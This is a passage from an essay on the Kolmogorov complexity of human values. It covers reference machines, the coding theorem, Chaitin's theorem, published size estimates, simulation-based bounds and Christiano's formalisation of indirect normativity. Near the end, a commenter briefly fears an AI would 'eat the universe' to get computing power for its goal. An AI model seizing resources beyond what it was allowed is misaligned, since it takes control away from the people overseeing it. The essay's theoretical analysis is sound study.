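Tromp's notes also apply the construction from the proof of the invariance theorem to actual programs. Putting the 232-bit interpreter in front of the 167-bit prime program gives a 399-bit program with the same output. With four copies of the interpreter in front, the program has 1,095 bits and still prints the primes, but the time needed for the first 210 bits of output rises from 0.04 seconds to almost five minutes. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time, though some other measures do.

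An interpreter of a few hundred or a few thousand bits is too short to hide a copy of a 100,000-bit V. So we might accept a machine as natural if it and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. K(V) on any machine that passed would differ from K(V) on the standard machine by at most the interpreter length allowed, and B would fail. Leike and Hutter consider this test and object that it only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

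They also show that a machine can pass the test and still be badly biased in other ways. Their example uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. They construct a machine that makes AIXI expect zero reward forever after any departure from a given policy. The agent then follows that policy for as long as it expects an average reward above some small threshold. If the threshold is one thousandth of the maximum, the biased machine needs only ten bits to imitate the ordinary one. The interpreter in the other direction contains a description of the policy, but that is short if the policy is to do nothing. A few bits of bias can therefore decide what an agent does while making almost no difference to a complexity of 100,000 bits.

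Leike and Hutter wrote in 2015 that no answer to the question of which machine to choose was in sight. The question was still open when Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen took it up again in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025). Researchers who need Kolmogorov complexity for an argument tend to assume a "reasonable" language without settling the question, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann do in their work on inferring values from behaviour.

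### Ordinary languages and what their libraries contain

A defender of the thesis can reply that nobody proposes to program an AI on B. People use ordinary languages, and the constants between those are small compared with the supposed complexity of human values. If K(V) is a million bits, the 5,200 bits of Tromp's C program are about half a percent of that. In the other direction, a C interpreter written in binary lambda calculus would surely be longer, but still small compared with a K(V) of many millions of bits.

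The strength of this reply depends on the size of V, which nobody has estimated. Arbital's hypothetical 1,000-byte specification is 8,000 bits long, and 5,200 bits is 65% of that. For the 4,000 bytes that fit on a page of code, it is still 16%. The reply therefore works if human values would fill a bookshelf, but works less well if the dispute is over whether they fit on a page. It does rule out one-bit machines, since no language in ordinary use has an interpreter that contains a specification of human values.

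Some languages come closer than others, however. A version of Python could have a library of working definitions of human concepts, with one function that detects whether a being is in pain, another that recognises friendship, and so on through the dictionary. In this language, Frankena's list of eighteen values with a weight for each would be nearly a complete program, at around 5,000 bits. The designers could have built the library for translation or for writing film scripts, without ever combining the concepts into an overall value judgement, so the language is not a trick in the way that B is.

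Suppose we add a library L to Python. The complexity of human values V in the extended language is about K(V|L) in ordinary Python. L can shorten the description of V by at most about K(L) bits, but if K(L) is a billion, that limit allows almost any reduction. Choosing a language then means choosing what background knowledge to assume, and two people may disagree about K(V) only because they assume different things.

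The library also makes the paperclip goal less complex. Paperclips are a human invention, so a program on a bare machine would have to define what counts as one, perhaps in terms of bent wire and sheets of paper. With the library, it calls one function. The library may well save more bits on V than on P, which would shrink the gap between them.

The thesis can exclude such a library on principle. Arbital's question is what an AI would need in order to do the right things "without further looking at humans". Someone would have to study people to write a function that recognises friendship, so a program that calls it relies on an indirect specification. On this reading, the proper reference machine contains no information about people.

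That is a reasonable requirement, but ordinary languages don't quite meet it. Python's standard library includes facts about human societies, such as calendars and time zones. These are of little help in specifying values, so it would be pedantic to reject Python over them. Libraries that fall between calendars and friendship are harder to judge. A library of human anatomy would help to define pain, and a library of economics would help to define fair exchange. The mathematics doesn't determine which of them count as looking at humans. The requirement also limits what defenders of the thesis can conclude. If they define K(V) on a machine that contains no information about people, they can infer little from a high K(V) about how much is still missing from a system that already contains a great deal of that information.

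### Counting every program

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to a different part of the definition. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that measuring only the shortest program is wrong, because an object can also be simple by having many programs that produce it. For example, someone who writes a program to draw a three-dimensional scene has to decide which point to call zero and which way the axes run. These decisions make the program longer, but any others would have led to a program of about the same length, so it seems wrong to count them as complexity of the scene.

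Soares's alternative uses algorithmic probability, the chance that a randomly generated program outputs a given object. If a coin flip decides each bit, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 1/2^n. Adding up over all programs p that output x,

P(x) = the sum of 1/2^(length of p),

and Soares's measure of complexity is −log₂ P(x). If x has only one program, this equals K(x). If x has two programs of 17 bits, it equals 16. And 256 programs of equal length are as good as one program that is eight bits shorter.

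Ranking by total probability instead of by shortest program can reverse the order. Suppose one 4-bit program predicts that the next digit is 0, three 5-bit programs predict that it is 1, and no other program matters. Ranking by shortest program puts 0 first. But the total probability is 1/16 for 0 and 3/32 for 1, so the odds are three to two in favour of 1. Solomonoff's method of prediction already adds up the probabilities, which Soares counts in favour of the proposal.

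For human values, the saving would come from arbitrary choices in how to write them down. A program that adds up Frankena's eighteen values can list them in any order without changing its verdicts. There are 18 factorial orders, or about 2^52.5, so counting all of these programs instead of one lowers the complexity by about 52 bits, which is 1% of the length of the list.

Commenters on the post pointed out that, for a fixed language, the two measures can differ only by a bounded amount. This is an established result called the coding theorem, and Leon Lang's *The coding theorem* gives a self-contained proof. For finite strings and self-delimiting programs, there is a constant c, which depends on the machine but not on x, such that

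K(x) − c ≤ −log₂ P(x) ≤ K(x).

The right-hand side holds because the shortest program for x alone contributes 1/2^K(x) to the total. The left-hand side means that a string with many long programs must also have a fairly short one. To find it, we run every program in parallel and keep a running total of each string's probability. Whenever the total for x first passes 1/2^n, we reserve a new codeword of about n bits for x. There are always enough codewords, because the probabilities of all the strings add up to at most 1. To decode a codeword, we repeat the procedure and see which string receives it. The decoder followed by a codeword is a program for x, so K(x) exceeds −log₂ P(x) by at most a constant, which is again the length of a piece of software, here the decoder, plus a couple of bits.

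Soares accepted the point in later edits to the post but held that a bounded difference can still matter. A constant of ten bits, for example, would let the many long programs outweigh the single short one by a factor of 1,024. A difference of that size is negligible for the claim that human values are complex. A constant of several thousand bits would matter more if V itself had only several thousand.

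In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, published in November 2025, Lang argues that the commenters were probably wrong about functions, which were Soares's subject. The proof of the coding theorem relies on recognising when a program has produced x. If x is a finite string, we can wait for the program to halt and read its output. But no general procedure can tell whether a program computes a given function that accepts infinitely many inputs, so we can't keep the running totals the proof needs. Lang doesn't rule out some other proof for functions. Human values are a finite string if we treat them as a table of verdicts on a fixed list of situations, so the coding theorem applies. If we treat them as a utility function over an unlimited range of outcomes, the two measures might differ by more.

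The answer still depends on the machine when every program is counted. On B, the input 0 comes up half the time, so the algorithmic probability of V is above 1/2 and Soares's measure gives human values less than one bit. Lang shows that the dependence can be worse than an additive constant for hypotheses that generate endless sequences. A universal machine remains universal if it is altered to accept the code for a hypothesis only when the code appears twice in a row. But a hypothesis that had a single code of 1,000 bits now needs 2,000, and one that needed a million bits now needs two million.

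## Can the complexity of human values be measured or proved?

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and on a string V that fully specifies human values, they would still have to find the shortest program that outputs V to determine K(V). No program can do this for every string, and any given set of mathematical axioms can prove that a string has high complexity only up to a fixed limit. Both results come from the Berry paradox.

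### Why no program computes K

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, states the paradox in terms of syllables. English has finitely many syllables, so only finitely many numbers have a description of twenty syllables or fewer, and there must be a smallest number without one. But "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in nineteen syllables.

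The English version of the paradox relies on the vague word "described". If we replace descriptions with programs, the paradox becomes a proof that no program can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose such a program, M, existed. We could then write a second program that uses M to check every string in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity is above some number B. If M and the search instructions take 10,000 bits and B is a million, writing B in self-delimiting form adds about 40 bits, so the whole program has about 10,040 bits. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction, so M can't exist. Making M larger doesn't help, because the number of bits needed to write B grows only with its logarithm, and we can always choose a B far larger than the program.

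Shen extends the argument to programs that return a lower bound for each string, meaning a number guaranteed not to exceed the string's complexity. If these bounds could be arbitrarily large, we could search for a string with a bound above a million and print it, which leads to the same contradiction. So every such program has an upper limit on the bounds it can return.

These results rule out methods that work for all strings. V is a single string, and some very short program prints the number K(V). Vitányi (2020) points out in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that K may still be computable for some individual strings. So uncomputability alone doesn't rule out finding K(V) by an argument specific to V.

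### Upper bounds without lower bounds

Upper bounds are easier, since any program that outputs V shows that K(V) is at most that program's length. Vitányi gives a systematic way to improve the bound for any string x, which is to run every program up to slightly longer than x for t steps and record the length of the shortest one that has halted with output x. As t increases, this length falls until it reaches K(x).

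We can't tell when the estimate has reached the true complexity of x, because a shorter program that is still running might eventually print x or might run forever, and no general procedure can decide which. For any t and any margin, there are infinitely many strings for which the estimate is still too high by more than that margin.

Vitányi also describes a fast procedure that, surprisingly, can turn any string into a fairly short list of programs, at least one of which produces the string and is within a constant number of bits of the shortest program that does. But no procedure can always pick that program out, because its length minus the constant would then give an unbounded computable lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible.

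### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin applied the same reasoning to proofs in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974), where he measured how hard theorems are to prove partly by the number of bits of axioms they require. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. The usual example is ZFC, the standard set theory, which is strong enough for almost all of mathematics. We assume the system is sound, meaning everything it proves is true.

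By Chaitin's theorem, every such system has a limit L such that the system can't prove "K(x) > L" for any particular string x, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings.

The proof uses a program that generates all the system's proofs one after another, stops at the first one that ends in a statement of the form "K(y) > L", and prints y. If L is 5,100 and the rest of the program takes 5,000 bits, the whole program takes about 5,025 bits, because writing the number 5,100 takes about 25. If the program ever found such a proof, it would print a string y that has no program of 5,100 bits or fewer, yet it would itself be a program for y of about 5,025 bits. So the system contains no such proof, and the program runs forever.

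The limit, L, is therefore only slightly more than the length of a program that generates the system's proofs, and such a program is quite short. *Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) reports Chaitin's result that, for a version of the programming language LISP, L is at most N + 2,359 bits if a program of N bits can encode the axioms. Baez asked a programmer to guess L for another reasonable language, and the programmer said a few kilobytes. Bédard suggests that the complexity of ZFC "might be 5000" bits, and Shen gives a rough ceiling of 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system and language.

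Recent work on small Turing machines supports the lower figures. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a machine with 7,910 states whose behaviour set theory cannot settle. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record for the smallest such machine has been 215 states since 21 October 2026. Newer machines like this one search through the proofs of set theory and halt if they find a contradiction. If set theory is sound, they never halt, but set theory can't prove that they don't.

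We can convert these records into bits. Each state needs two rules, one for each symbol the machine might read, and each rule gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. A machine with 215 states therefore has 430 rules of 10 bits each, or 4,300 bits in total. The 2016 machine needs about 237,000 bits. Chaitin's program would be somewhat longer than 4,300 bits, since it also has to recognise statements about complexity. In a language whose programs are tables like these, L for set theory is therefore probably a few thousand bits.

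Researchers have determined which five-state Turing machines halt. The rules of such a machine take about 50 bits, so if we write programs as Turing machine rules, we can list everything that machines of that size print and prove that any other string needs a larger machine. They have not yet done this for six-state machines.

One qualification for human values is that L depends on the language, and Baez notes that strange choices can make it as big or small as we like. Earlier we designed a machine, W, that loops forever on every program of a million bits or less that would otherwise print V. Anyone who knows this design can prove that human values take more than a million bits on W, but the proof depends only on how we built W, so we learn nothing about people from it.

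The theorem also applies only to strings written out in full. Bédard proves that, for every n, the first n bits of a number called Ω, the probability that a random program halts, have a complexity of at least n bits minus a constant. This is consistent with the theorem because any formal system can determine only a limited number of Ω's bits, so when n is large it can't identify the string whose complexity has been proved. A similar proof for human values would require a mathematical definition of V from which nobody could work out what V is.

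### What the limit means for the thesis

The complexity-of-value thesis is a claim about a lower bound on the complexity of human values. In Yudkowsky's wording, the preferences of an AI that did the right thing without studying humans further "would need to contain a large amount of data". Chaitin's theorem applies to this kind of claim.

If L is 5,000 bits, set theory could not prove that human values don't fit into Arbital's imaginary 1,000 bytes, which is 8,000 bits. Even if L is Shen's 100,000 bits, it could not prove that they don't fit on four pages of code. Stronger axioms raise the limit only by making the system more complex, so proving that K(V) is above a million bits would require a system with a complexity of roughly a million bits. Adding "K(V) > 1,000,000" as an axiom would assume the thesis.

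A single short program that produced V, the full description of human values, could refute the claim that those values are complex. If V were written down, we could run the program and compare its output with V. Since nobody has written V down, we would have to compare the program's output with people's judgments, and a program that matched them on every case tested might still fail on the next one. In practice, such a program would therefore be persuasive evidence against the claim, but not conclusive.

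The lack of a proof doesn't count against the thesis. Shen points out that a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, and that this can't be proved in set theory either. We still believe it because we know that coin flips produced the record.

### Does an uncomputable quantity mean anything?

One response to these theorems is to dismiss Kolmogorov complexity altogether. A reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog called the concept "ill-posed" and gave Feigenbaum's constants as an example. These are two numbers from chaos theory that a short program can calculate, but nobody knew that until the theory existed. The reader asked whether the constants' complexity had suddenly dropped at that point.

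Aaronson, in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2011), replied that it had not, any more than a number becomes composite when someone first writes it down. K(x) is exactly defined once we fix a language, even though we can't compute it. Aaronson added that upper bounds can be useful on their own. For example, researchers measure how similar two DNA sequences are by compressing each one separately with the program gzip, then compressing the two together and seeing how much space the joint file saves.

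*Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) points out that the most concise description of a set of physical laws is also uncomputable in general. Physicists still look for simpler laws and sometimes find them.

This seems to me a complete answer to the charge of meaninglessness, but it supports the thesis less than it might appear to. The DNA method works because the comparison needs only upper bounds, whereas the thesis needs a lower one. In *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin wrote that program length is the right concept of complexity for metamathematics, the study of mathematical proof, but not for physics, biology or economics. Human values are surely closer to biology and economics than to metamathematics.

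### Evidence short of proof

Probability can make us nearly certain of a statement that we can't prove. Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, consider tossing a coin n times and adding an axiom that the resulting string has complexity at least n − 1,000. The chance that this axiom is false is at most 1 in 2^1000. They prove that we can safely keep adding such axioms as long as the sum of their chances of error stays negligible.

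They also prove that the new axioms don't help settle any statement fixed in advance. If random axioms with a total error probability of ε gave us a chance greater than ε of proving the statement, the original system could already prove it. "K(V) is above a million bits" is a fixed statement about a fixed string, so adding axioms chosen by coin flips won't help prove it. We would need evidence about the process that produced V, which the counting argument also lacks.

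The other kind of evidence is that people have tried to find short descriptions and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on where the string came from. For example, gzip would barely shrink the binary digits of π, even though a short program can generate them. Vitányi assumes that natural data contain no such mathematical constructions and mostly have regularities that a good compressor finds. On that assumption, the compressed file is not much longer than the shortest program. Vitányi also cites a more rigorous version. If the data come from a known class of models, one can compute an estimate of the complexity whose chance of being wrong by more than k bits falls exponentially as k increases.

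*Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) says that how well ordinary compressors estimate Kolmogorov complexity depends on the system that produced the data. The estimates should be reasonable for a system with very limited computing ability, such as a simple device with a fixed memory, but not for a system that has high computing ability or produces many patterns that only look random. Human brains have a great deal of computing ability, so by this criterion, failing to compress human values is only weak evidence that they are complex.

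Nobody has a file containing V to compress. The nearest equivalent is the record of philosophers' failed attempts to reduce value to one principle. Centuries of failure are much better evidence about what people can find than about what exists, so they support Arbital's version of the thesis, which is about what people could reliably know, more than they support a high K(V).

### Published estimates

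A few people have tried to put a number on the complexity of human values anyway. The most detailed attempt is *Just How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?*, a post on LessWrong that arrives at a range of 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, or roughly a billion to ten trillion bits. It combines several rough estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Assumed content | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes | Humans and enough crop species to feed them, as input to a simulation | About 10 GB |
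| Textbooks | 100 books of 1,000 pages on each of 100 subjects | 100 GB, or 1 TB with illustrations |
| Zookeeping | Ten such books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine | 100 MB, or 1 GB with illustrations |
| Parenting | Ten times the content of a handful of good books | 100 MB |

The genome figure is an upper bound that assumes almost unlimited computing power, and the post sets it aside for that reason. The textbook figure would be an upper bound if the books were enough, which is a guess. Neither figure is evidence against a much shorter description. Every figure in the table could still be correct if K(V) were only 5,000 bits.

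The zookeeping and parenting figures relate to conditional complexity, because they count only the information a person needs beyond what they already have. A zookeeper who reads twenty books already has a human brain, a language and years of experience with animals. The post acknowledges this for parents, who are good at imagining how other humans will react, and compensates by giving the AI a future language model. It then leaves the model out of the count, on the grounds that people will build one anyway.

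The post therefore estimates K(G|M) rather than K(V), where M is the language model and G is a specification good enough to start from. Its range is for how much information about people an AI would need at the start to go on learning safely. The post says outright that this is not an estimate of the final, complete values, which it says would probably be "truly vast" in any useful format.

Both quantities are useful, but they aren't interchangeable. Suppose M takes up 8 GB and G needs another 100 MB once M is available. Without M, we can conclude only that K(G) is at most about 8.1 GB. A commenter on the post similarly argued that the complexity of human values given a snapshot of the internet is much lower than their complexity from scratch, and much more relevant to AI systems that have learned from such data.

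The 8 GB figure comes from a comment on another post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*. The commenter observed that some language models have only eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Stored at one byte each, they take up 8 GB, and such a model contains a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it has learned. This is the best of the upper bounds, because the file exists and people can test it. The bound is 64 billion bits, plus a little for the program that runs the model. But it applies only to the approximation, and whether that is close enough to V is a separate dispute.

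The commenter would have liked to measure what fraction of the parameters deals with goodness. If it were 1%, the figure would drop to 80 MB. But that would again be a conditional complexity, because those parameters work only with the rest of the model.

### Few dimensions and short descriptions

The post itself argues that human values are learnable because evolution squeezed motivation through a small number of channels. It supports this with a formula by the AI researchers Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning a reward function by watching an expert. If the reward depends on k features of a situation, it is enough to observe m demonstrations, where

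m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the acceptable error, δ is the chance of failure, and γ is closer to 1 the further ahead the expert plans. The post sets ε to 0.1, δ to 0.05 and γ to 0.99, which corresponds to planning about 100 steps ahead. With 1,000 features, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations, about 175 times the 120 million it gives with ten.

The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but it doesn't show that fewer would fail. The post therefore treats an upper bound as a lower bound, another case of this error, when it concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

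The number of features also doesn't determine how long a reward function's description is. The formula assumes that the learner can already compute every feature. Suppose there are ten features, such as whether anyone is in pain, and each takes a million bits to define. If the weights that combine them take 16 bits each, the reward function takes only 160 bits to describe given the features, but it could take ten million bits without them. Conversely, a reward function with 1,000 easily computed features has a short description if a simple rule generates both the features and their weights.

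The same issue came up in the comments, where one commenter offered further evidence that values have few dimensions. When researchers train a language model to write bad code, it may also start giving false medical advice and praising Hitler, and often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control the whole change. Another commenter replied that such a direction marks how good or bad something is according to an understanding of goodness that the model already has. A model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The first commenter admitted to having been "a bit glib", and the 8 GB figure came up in working out where the model's conception of goodness is stored.

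A related argument holds that, because the genome is small, whatever generates human values and can't be learned from the environment is no more complex than tens or hundreds of fuzzy face detectors. Someone who described this argument in a question under *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* asked whether it contradicts the complexity-of-value thesis. The *Bottleneck* post cites a similar estimate by the researcher Steven Byrnes, that the part of the brain that steers behaviour would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Three thousand lines of 40 characters would be about a million bits, roughly a thousandth of the lowest figure in the table.

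The commenter who raised the elephant example also answered this, arguing that what a mind comes to value depends on its experience as well as its built-in rewards, and that a lifetime of experience is a very large body of data. So the length of the built-in part doesn't limit the length of the result. The commenter doubted that human values are simple, but thought they can't be large enough to use up all the spare capacity of a human brain.

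The *Bottleneck* post proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a system that predicts people's choices between pairs of options should improve quickly, then level off after about 150 comparisons. This result would be good evidence about k, but it would leave K(V) open because the system would already contain definitions of the ten features.

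## Would a short program with unlimited running time capture human values?

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length in bits, not its running time. By this measure, a 20,000-bit program that takes 10^100 years to finish is fifty times simpler than a million-bit program that finishes in a second. Human values may have a short but very slow program. People are the result of physical processes whose laws seem to fit on a few pages, so a program could in principle simulate the universe from the beginning, find humanity in it, and work out what the people there value. The length of that program is an upper bound on K(V), the complexity of human values.

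### What the simulation costs in bits

The program needs the laws of physics, the initial conditions, a way to locate humanity, the outcomes of any chance events, and a rule for reading values off the people it finds. Adding up the lengths gives

K(V) ≤ laws + initial conditions + location + chance events + reading rule + a fixed overhead.

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) estimates that the laws of physics would take about ten pages of C code, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and guesses that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long. Both figures are rough, because physicists don't yet have the theory that the code would express. It would combine the standard model of particle physics with a theory of gravity, and Hutter admits that the two are probably inconsistent as they stand.

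Specifying a location in space and time takes few bits because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. If humanity could be in any of 10^50 places and the program lists them in a fixed order, picking one takes log₂ 10^50, or about 166 bits. If there are also 10^61 moments to choose from, roughly the age of the universe in Planck times (the smallest unit of time in common use in physics), picking one takes another 203 bits. Hutter gets an even lower figure by sorting objects by age. With this ordering, it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits for Earth from eight planets, and 33 bits for one person from seven billion.

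| Part of the program | Bits | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 16,000 to 160,000 | Hutter's rough estimate |
| Initial conditions | 1,000 | Assumption |
| Place | 166 | Assumption of 10^50 places |
| Moment | 203 | Assumption of 10^61 moments |
| Chance events | From zero to enormous | Depends on the physics |
| Reading rule | Unknown | Nobody has written one |

Without the last two rows, the total is about 17,400 bits using the lower figure for the laws and 161,400 bits using the higher one. Even the higher total is thousands of times smaller than the published estimates based on textbooks.

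A short program that generates human beings would be a problem for anyone who holds that K(V) is enormous but K(V|H) is small, where V is human values and H is a detailed record of human beings. Both can be true only if K(H) is also enormous. If a 17,400-bit program generates the people, K(H) is not much more than 17,400 bits, even though a detailed record of everyone on Earth would fill a great many hard drives.

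The argument applies to more than values. *War and Peace* has more than half a million words, but the same program could locate a printed copy and read the letters off the page. If the simulation shows that human values are simple, it also shows that every printed book is simple. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this as a problem for attempts to describe people mathematically. If a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist mostly of that description, and we will have learned nothing about the person.

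Some people who think that human values are complex accept that a short program with unlimited running time might capture them. According to Arbital, a fairly simple Turing machine, with perhaps 100 states, might pick out value by re-running entire evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species to find one that resembled humanity. A machine of that size has 200 rules of about 9 bits each, so the program would take about 1,800 bits, less than a quarter of Arbital's imaginary 1,000-byte specification. The figure of 100 states is only an example, and nobody has designed such a machine.

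The commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* who compared goodness to elephants made a similar concession. They doubted that values are simple only when description length is measured "under realistic computational bounds". With infinite computing power, they wrote, "just a few bits" would be enough, because simple physical laws ultimately generated both the brain's built-in rewards and the experience it learned from.

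### Chance events and quantum branches

A program in Kolmogorov's sense has no source of randomness. If physics is truly random, the program has to contain the outcome of every random event that matters, which takes one bit for each event with two equally likely results. Physicists generally take quantum theory to be truly random, and Hutter notes that this adds "huge additive constants" to otherwise elegant theories. Suppose that human values depend on a billion such events, including mutations and chance meetings between our ancestors. Recording their outcomes takes a billion bits, so the 17,400 bits for physics add almost nothing to the program's length.

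But the program can use any history that leads to V, not just the actual one. If a random run of the universe leads to V with probability 1/2^h, then about h bits are enough to specify such a run. The counting argument gives a lower bound of nearly h bits, as long as no other set of values was much more likely. So K(V) is between about h and h plus the number of bits needed to describe the physics and the reading rule.

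The answer again depends on how much of what people value is accidental, which the evolutionary argument left open. The simulation is a short description of human values only if h is small. If h is large, even unlimited running time won't shorten the program much.

A program could avoid recording the accidents by simulating every possible outcome. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, all of these outcomes happen, each in its own branch of the universe. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, suggested that the complexity of the universe is close to zero. On this view, most of the vast amount of information needed to fully describe even a rabbit is only apparent, because we see a single branch. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* replied that several physical processes, including the evaporation of black holes, could count as evidence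 against a universe with so little information.

Even if Tegmark is right, the saving disappears when the program must also specify which branch is ours. Picking out one of 2^h equally likely branches takes h bits, the same as recording the outcomes. Hutter illustrates this with the string 1 10 11 100 101…, which joins all the whole numbers in binary. A tiny program prints it, and it contains every finite string, including V and a complete description of our universe. But specifying where V begins generally takes about as many bits as writing V out.

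Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed that apparently random events come from a short program, like the random numbers in a computer game, though nobody has found such a program. If he is right, a description of the universe would not need to record the outcomes of these events, and even a million coin flips would have a short description.

People argued about the location term online as early as 2010. One commenter suggested that a drive to have grandchildren roughly captures human values. Another objected that different species pursue grandchildren in very different ways, so a description would also need our genes, our early environment and our exact place in history and among the quantum branches. The first replied that a galaxy, a star, a planet, a latitude, a longitude and a time would be enough, and that an AI built on Earth shares our environment anyway. The figures above support the reply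 for coordinates, which take a few hundred bits, but not for quantum branches. The point about a shared environment concerns conditional complexity, because it treats the environment as an input that doesn't add to the description's length.

Specifying the running time can also take many bits. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, considers a physical system that has settled into equilibrium and then runs for an extremely long time. A program that simulates the system's history to produce its present state must include the exact number of steps, which can take as many bits as the state itself. The program is then no shorter than one that simply prints the state. Humanity lives early enough in the history of the universe that 203 bits suffice to specify the time.

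### A rule for reading off values

Once the program has found humanity, it still has to derive V from a large collection of particles. Arbital states that nobody currently knows a simple rule that takes in observations of humans and returns their true values. Whether people's behaviour determines their values is also disputed. If the shortest rule for deriving V from the particles takes a million bits, the simulation doesn't make human values simple, however short the code for the physics is.

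An unknown rule could still be short. One serious candidate uses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means specifying a goal by a process that would arrive at it, without stating the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which the utility of a world is how good I would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The line is short because it uses the word "I" to refer to a person without describing them.

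Christiano (2012) turned this idea into a precise definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The LessWrong post announcing the essay, *formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below the post explain how the definition works.

1. Researchers collect detailed brain-imaging data from one person. The definition then searches through possible models of that person's brain for one that explains the data.
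2. The modelled person gets access to an imaginary computer with unlimited power. A mathematical definition of a Turing machine is enough to specify it, and so is a version of Python with unlimited memory.
3. The person thinks for as long as necessary. Christiano expected that someone in this position would first create a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues.
4. The process ends by producing a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

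Most of these parts are short. Tromp's 232-bit interpreter describes a computer with unlimited memory, and a search through all possible models takes only a few lines of code. The brain data makes up most of the definition, at 8 billion bits if we assume one gigabyte. But the physics simulation could produce the person instead of relying on a scan, which would take 17,400 bits plus 33 to identify the person. If the code that connects the simulated brain to the computer takes another 100,000 bits, which is a guess, the whole program is under 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, not counting chance events.

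It is much less certain that the program would output human values. Christiano called the proposal the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. Commenters on the announcement worried that a person alone with unlimited computing power might go mad, spend eternity on simulated pleasures, or drift towards different values. One pointed out that small early choices could have large effects on the result. Another suspected that the simulated people would direct the AI to serve them instead of us.

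The process might also never end. Kolmogorov complexity counts only programs that halt, and Christiano acknowledged that the simulated person could accidentally start an infinite loop. A rule that stops any calculation after a million years would prevent this, but the person is supposed to be able to run calculations of any length.

These objections all concern the person and the instructions. They could rule out this version of the proposal, but they don't show that every adequate version is long. For example, specifying a wiser person among seven billion candidates still takes only 33 bits, although someone would first have to know whom to choose.

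### A definition that nobody can run

The most common reply to the simulation argument is, correctly, that no computer could run the program. K(V) doesn't depend on whether anyone can run it, but Arbital's version of the thesis does, because it covers only workable and acceptable methods of building AI.

Running the program could also be morally wrong, since a simulation detailed enough to reproduce human history would presumably reproduce the people, along with their wars and famines. Arbital uses the term mindcrime for harm to conscious minds inside a computation, and running the 100-state machine would be mindcrime on an enormous scale. Christiano's proposal might avoid this if the AI never runs the simulation. But commenters noted that the person inside it, who has unlimited computing power, might face the same moral problem if they try to recreate other people from simulated worlds.

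Defenders of indirect normativity replied that an AI can often reason about a program without running it. People can predict that someone who reflected for a long time would not approve of torture, even though they can't simulate that person's brain, so an AI with human-level intelligence could too. Others were less confident, and one feared that the AI would "eat the universe" to get enough computing power for the calculation.

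In the sharpest objection, a commenter replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled fingerprint of a file. The definition would first search all possible files for the one that matches the hash, then continue as before, so it would still specify the same number. But an AI that couldn't break the hash would learn nothing about the person from the definition, so it couldn't tell from it whether torture raises or lowers the number. Christiano answered that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask them. The commenter doubted this, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally enough for the AI to connect the answer to its goal.

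To match only one plausible scan, the hash has to contain about as many bits as it takes to tell the plausible scans apart, so a definition that uses the hash isn't much shorter than one that includes a well-compressed scan. An AI might be able to use one of these definitions but not the other, even though Kolmogorov complexity gives them nearly the same score.

### Charging for running time

An obvious remedy is to include running time in the measure. Variants of Kolmogorov complexity that do so are forms of time-bounded complexity. The best known is Kt, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in the 1970s:

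Kt(x) is the smallest value of (length of p + log₂ of the number of steps p takes) over all programs p that output x.

Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. Levin chose the logarithm because Kt then measures how hard it is to find x by systematic search. If we try all programs and give shorter ones more time, we reach x after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps. The charge for running time is very small by comparison with program length:

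| Steps | Roughly equivalent to | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | A second on an ordinary processor | 30 |
| 3 × 10^25 | A year on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second | 85 |
| 10^120 | Simulating the history of the universe (assumption) | 399 |

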